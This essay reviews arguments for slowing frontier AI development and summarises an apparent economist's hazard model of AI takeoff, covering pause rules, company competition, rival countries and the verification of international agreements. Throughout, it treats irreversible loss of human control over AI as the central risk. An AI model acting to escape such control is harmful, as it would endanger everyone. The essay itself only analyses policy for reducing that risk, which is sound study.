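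Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US can slow down without falling behind China because its main advantage is in chips. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but its research lead is only a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as many chips as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American company could give up some of that speed and still keep pace.

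Whether an American company would keep its lead under a cap on capability research depends on how strict the cap is. Suppose its Chinese rival spends 66 percent of its computing power on capability research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example. An American company with 3.5 times as many chips and a 15 percent cap would have only about 80 percent as much research compute (3.5 × 15 / 66 ≈ 0.8). A cap of about 38 percent would leave it with twice as much as its rival. Parrack's argument therefore supports a moderate cap much better than one strict enough to gain a year, unless American companies combine their research or China also slows down.

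Slowing the American companies would also slow their Chinese competitors to some extent. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones and could steal algorithms or the models themselves, so they would have less to copy if the leading American models improved more slowly. Parrack adds that a lead is of little use if China can steal it overnight, and that American companies need time to improve their security. By Parrack's account, accidents have also delayed OpenAI by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and the canceled release, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems to.

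Even if these arguments are right, they justify only a limited delay. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei thinks the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as the US could without losing.

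### Whether one company should pause alone

A campaign called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA, urges people at AI companies to stop building dangerous AI even if nobody else does, and to warn the public. Scott Alexander opposes making this the main strategy. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that he would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second choice is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

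If both fail, Alexander wants to keep open a third option, which Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The more careful companies would build powerful AI as early as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases a group that considers itself the good side speeds up dangerous technology to stay ahead.

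In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that a lead allows a company to be careful, and that if the leaders paused, others would catch up and companies would take more risks. This is a good reason against a long, unconditional pause by a single company, which would gain little more time than the company's lead and let somebody else build superintelligence first.

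The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander criticized a weak version of the unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops training frontier models, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves its researchers to alignment and products. The company invites others to join and resumes training if they don't, so it risks only part of its lead. It also doesn't have to wait for competitors to agree on what counts as capability research, which could take a long time.

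Alexander might answer that a company could promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that this would be easier to arrange than a unilateral pause. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors had paused, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. A unilateral pause wouldn't require that judgment.

Irving's version is a more convincing way to buy time than a permanent stop or an outright race. If no competitors join, the world loses and gains little, but if they do, the delay could be much longer than the first company's lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look, although he believes anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue.

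Anthropic's six-week delay is close to a small test of Irving's idea, since the company wants others to follow (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). But Anthropic has not made resuming depend on what its competitors do, and other research continues. What competitors do by January will therefore be weak evidence of how they would respond to a longer pause.

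### Whether investment would return

Some people fear that a pause would last far longer than intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on steadily better chips and rapidly growing investment. Investors put in money partly because others do, and they are easily frightened. If a pause broke that momentum, investment would be hard to restart, and AI progress would depend only on slow improvements in chips.

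Katja Grace thinks this is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it, and that stopping too little is far more dangerous than stopping too much.

Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the six-week delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors don't seem to have minded so far. This is weak evidence of how they would react to a real pause, because six weeks is short and the company is still selling its existing models.

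The danger to investment also depends on the kind of rule. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving chips away from capability research raises the share of chips serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. A company could therefore earn more from its existing models while developing new ones more slowly, provided customers want the extra capacity. A ban on selling new models would slow takeoff less but threaten revenue much more.

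If wolajacy is right, a pause would delay AI for longer than its supporters expect. Companies would also buy fewer chips during the pause, leaving a smaller hardware overhang when development resumed. So the objection is not a reason to doubt that a pause would slow takeoff. The objection matters to people who believe that losing the benefits of AI for decades would be worse than the risk of building it soon.

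## Models of whether a slower takeoff is a safer one

A slower takeoff gives people more time to learn how to control AI, but it also exposes them for longer to systems they can't yet control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff because they expected the learning to matter more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) puts both effects into equations, so readers can see which assumptions favor a delay. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same model in companion papers about competition between companies, agreements between countries, and who should pay for safety research.

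### The equations

The model covers the period from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). A company's computing power, K, doubles every six months whatever the company does. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of this computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. If x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, then

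growth of F per month = φ(F) × √(x × K)

The square root means four times as many chips make research twice as fast. The term φ(F) represents Good's feedback loop, which makes research at TED-AI ten times as fast as at the start with the same chips. Computing power also grows eightfold during an 18-month takeoff, so research ends up about 28 times as fast (10 × √8). The second half of the rise in capability takes only about three months.

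Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. If s is the share of computing power spent on it, then

growth of S per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05))

A company does half of its usual learning without dedicated chips, by studying the products it already runs. The other half needs dedicated chips, and adding more of them has diminishing returns. As a result, the company would learn only 2.7 times as fast even if it moved all of its chips to safety research.

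The last equation gives the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of F per month] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a system of capability F. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence*. Gan compares the two to a climber's risks on a high mountain, where thin air is a danger every day and a fall is a danger on every stretch. Climbing more slowly means more days in thin air but the same distance. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves them.

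The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's baseline assumes an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to H = 1.39. The length and the chance of catastrophe both come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the rise in capability, and that the hazard ends once AI reaches TED-AI.

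### A year of safety research before takeoff

Suppose researchers complete a year of safety work, at the usual rate, before takeoff begins. They start with S = 12 × 0.086 ≈ 1.03, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to about 0.49, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 39 percent.

This benefit follows almost directly from another assumption, the figure of 0.086. Gan chose it so that a year-long pause at the start of takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's estimate for a system of government-enforced safety cases. The pause lowers the chance slightly less than work done beforehand would, because the first system remains a danger during the pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If researchers learned half as much in a year,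 the chance would fall only to 56 percent.

In this example takeoff still lasts 18 months, because S does not appear in the equation for capability. Safety work done in advance therefore makes takeoff less dangerous without slowing it. The model also assumes that better alignment does not let developers check AI's work less and hand over more of the research. Gan tests a version in which a fifth of the computing power spent on safety also advances capability. In that version, a year-long pause devoted to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 49 percentage points instead of 55.

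### Rules that tie speed to risk

If a rule limits how dangerous development may be at any moment, better safety research makes takeoff faster, because a company that would exceed the limit has to slow down until it has learned enough about safety to comply. In Gan's example, the rule allows each of three companies a risk of about 1.6 percent a month, or a total hazard of 0.049. At the assumed rate of learning, the rule delays AI by up to 12 months. If companies learned half as much from safety research, the delay would be up to 33 months.

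The company may also have too little time to satisfy the rule. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be 57 times the limit, so S has to reach at least ln 57 ≈ 4.05. That takes 17 months even if the company uses all of its chips for safety research. If a rival leaves room for only 12 months of delay, the company has 30 months in total. No plan can then meet both the risk limit and the deadline if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. The 57 percent threshold stays the same if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent, provided the limit becomes stricter to match.

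Limiting monthly risk also does little to limit total risk. If the hazard stayed at 0.049 for all 30 months, H would be 1.48 and the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed.

In the safest plan Gan describes, the company spends a year only on safety research and then follows its original path a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of them instead of 50, and safety research can use the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. A shorter version starts with seven and a half months of safety research and gives customers some chips afterwards. It leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose about half the value of the first two years' services.

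### When a delay adds danger

The benefit of pausing for one more month is approximately

knowledge gained in a month × hazard still ahead − hazard of the current system

At the start of takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117, so a month's pause removes 0.117 from the cumulative hazard. After about month 16 the result is negative. The current system is already very dangerous by then, and little danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce. (The calculation assumes that the company keeps its usual level of safety research and later resumes the same path.)

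The timing and use of a delay can therefore matter more than its length. Each rule below delays AI by up to a year. In both columns, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if safety research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 16 percent | 60 percent |
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | 20 percent | 54 percent |
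| Pause, with research chips moved to customers | 63 percent | 69 percent |
| Limit on monthly risk | 65 percent | Over 99 percent |
| Only older models may do AI research | 68 percent | 87 percent |

The last two rules cause most of their delay late in takeoff, when each extra month is most dangerous. The first two move chips into safety research early, and they lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten versions of the model that Gan tried. The versions varied how much people learn from safety research, whether those lessons still apply to stronger AI, and whether danger continues after takeoff. The limit on monthly risk raised the chance of catastrophe in some versions and lowered it in others. The advantage of early safety research is therefore much better supported than any single percentage in the table.

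If nothing were learned from safety research, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 points, because the company would spend longer at every level of capability. The rule about older models would raise it by 17 points. An early year-long pause would still lower it by almost 5 points, because chips accumulate during the pause and the company later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. The usual worry is that such an overhang makes a pause more dangerous. It lowers the risk here because Gan's model assumes that the step hazard depends on how far AI advances, regardless of speed. If a given advance is more dangerous when it happens suddenly, the same pause could raise the risk.

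Gan also tests Amodei's point that a pause can come too early. In an 18-month takeoff, if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early lessons become useless, the best time to begin a year-long pause is month 9. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 points, compared with 45 for pausing at once, so starting too early makes little difference. If only one of these assumptions holds, the best time is within about the first two months. In a 36-month takeoff where both hold, starting too early reduces the benefit by about 6 points.

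*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that waiting for a safer superintelligence also prolongs exposure to other risks, such as those from asteroids and from other new technologies. These risks matter little if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 75 percent. If that chance were 5 percent, a year's pause that reduced the cumulative hazard in the same proportion would lower the chance to about 2 percent. The pause would still improve the odds of survival unless the chance of another kind of catastrophe that year exceeded about 3 percent.

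### Safety research at customers' expense

A company can also reduce danger without delaying AI by moving chips from serving customers to safety research. In the companion paper on this question, Gan finds that raising the share of chips used for safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent.

Doing more of the safety research early lowers the chance to 51 percent, while customers give up the same amount, about two months' worth of average services during takeoff. The company starts with more than a third of its chips on safety research and returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to TED-AI. Customers give up less at the start because chips are scarcer and models are weaker, and the knowledge gained then protects every later system. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14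 percent.

A safer takeoff doesn't have to be a slower one. But a 51 percent chance of catastrophe is still terrible, and all the plans that bring it below 10 percent involve delay. As safety research takes more chips from customers, the chips customers have left become more valuable, and eventually it sacrifices less value to take chips from capability research as well.

Gan calculates that this point comes sooner for a company that already gives customers a small share of its chips. Taking chips from capability research is better than taking them from customers if the research normally uses more than 64 percent of the chips. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and safety work. The result depends on how quickly the value of extra service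 to customers diminishes, which Gan assumes rather than measures. If it diminishes more slowly, taking the chips from customers can be better even when they would gain little from an earlier TED-AI.

### Competing companies

Companies competing to reach TED-AI first have reasons to go faster than would be best even for them as a group. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each hope to win most of the market but bear only part of the danger they create. In the model, they finish takeoff in 18 months. A common limit on research, chosen to give the companies the best joint result, would stretch takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent.

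Gan set the strength of competition to produce the 18 months. The 69 months are a result, but they depend on companies learning about safety at the same rate for almost six years. For a slower takeoff to be safer, the danger also has to grow with capability. If every system were equally dangerous per month and upgrades carried no risk of their own, going slower would only lengthen the time exposed to the danger.

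A company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because the others slow down only part of the way. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model every company still gains as much as before from going faster.

Publishing research would remove the incentive to race, because if every company released its findings at once, none could get ahead. All three would slow to the pace set by their common limit, but foreign competitors would get the findings too.

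### A rival country

Rules that make one country's AI safer can make the world less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that is six months behind, learns about safety half as fast, and doesn't slow down. The second country would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it makes most of its early progress by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes.

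If both countries race, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80 percent. Limiting monthly risk in the leading country lowers the danger from its own AI, ignoring the other country's, from 75 to 65 percent. But it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. Letting only older models do research raises the global chance from 80 to 87 percent. Under both rules, the leader slows down near the end, which gives the less careful country time to build systems that are almost as capable. A 12-month pause at the start, with the research chips used for safety work instead, lowers the global chance to 29 percent.

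These figures assume that the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from both countries, for example by using its AI for defense. If the second country remains dangerous until it reaches TED-AI too, the chance is 99 percent for the race and 94 percent for the early pause. Whether the winner can protect everyone else therefore matters more than the choice between most of the rules.

### How long an agreement can last

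If both countries pause for a year and do safety research, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 27 percent. A two-year pause lowers it to 7 percent. But if the second country's AI remains dangerous after the first country finishes, a two-year pause lowers it only to 79 percent.

But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret project in the second country could catch up with the leader's frozen AI in 12 months if it began on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover such a project and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

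To estimate when this would end an agreement, Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for a shared pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 for an open race. Inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m times per month, and the other country has w months in which to respond. The project escapes discovery with probability e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

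This requires m × w to be at least 0.383, which corresponds to about a 32 percent chance of catching the project in time. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27 × m. A country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept an m of at most 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056. The response time, w, must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months, and it falls below that after month 18.9.

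The exact month is a poor guide to a real treaty because it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. Requiring both countries to do the same verified safety research extends it to month 25.5. If the second country had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement would work without cheaper inspections. Gan also assumed milder dangers for this calculation than for the rest of the model. With the dangers assumed elsewhere in the model, the agreement works only between about months 6 and 10.

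The shrinking response time is a more robust result, since it appeared in every variation Gan tried that left any time to respond. It is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the US and China would pause for five years from 2035. Negotiators could try to make inspections cheaper over time, or address the cause directly by limiting the number of new chips.

The calculation also assumes that surpassing the leader's frozen AI is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation of a secret advance, the leader restarts at the end of the 36-month pause and still reaches TED-AI first, so cheating would be much less tempting if only the final result mattered.

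### Whether rivals want to cheat

A country may not want to race if it believes that its own AI could destroy it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks AI competition may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. He argues that people too often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

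In one example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival will rush, you have good reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing raises your risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. A country that assumes its rival will cheat can therefore start a race that both wanted to avoid.

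Gan's payoffs describe a prisoner's dilemma, but a modest change turns them into a stag hunt. Gan assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if one country secretly advances alone. If that chance were 40 percent, the value of a successful secret advance would fall from 3.2 to 2.2, below the 2.5 for cooperating. Neither country would then want to break the agreement, so it would not fail as it does at month 18.9 in Gan's model. This holds only if both governments believe in the danger. Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't may race regardless of what others do.

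Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. If people need more time to survive, he argues, refusing to slow down amounts to "our plan is to die". Any restraint that outlasts the leader's head start needs cooperation, and better algorithms make cooperation harder because they are difficult to monitor and make any chips that escape an agreement more powerful. The secret project in Gan's model benefits only from additional chips, so hidden progress in algorithms could shorten the response time further.

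Restraint can also do harm in ways that Gan's equations leave out. An international authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might concentrate power dangerously. Democracies might fall behind authoritarian governments, or a badly designed pause might cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith wants governments to build the ability to slow AI down, and thinks that even a short or partial slowdown could help. But he accepts that the available ways of slowing down may sometimes be worse than going ahead, even when a significant risk of misaligned AI remains.

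### Many small steps

A slow takeoff may also make people less careful. The first nuclear test was an obvious point at which to stop and check, and physicists calculated beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, concluding that it could not. If AI instead improves through a hundred small upgrades, no single upgrade may seem important enough to delay, and each one that goes well makes the next seem safer. But if each upgrade carries an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent.

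A slow takeoff also gives people years to become dependent on AI. By the time AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping, hospitals, power grids and armies may rely on it, and the people warning about it may have been wrong several times before. A slow takeoff probably also gives more companies and countries time to build powerful AI, and any of them could make a fatal mistake.

However, in a slow takeoff, changes are smaller and easier to test, outsiders have more time to step in, and mistakes made with weaker systems are less likely to be fatal. These substantial advantages probably make a slow takeoff safer overall, but only if someone uses the time to check the systems.

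In Gan's model, dividing a large advance into small ones doesn't by itself change the step hazard, because the total distance is the same. In reality, k(F) would be lower if developers tested each new system carefully and higher if they stopped paying attention. Safety knowledge would also grow more slowly if companies spent less on it after a run of harmless upgrades. Outside reviews that take months, as METR's did, cannot guide decisions about upgrades that arrive every few weeks, unless developers have to wait for the result before the next upgrade.
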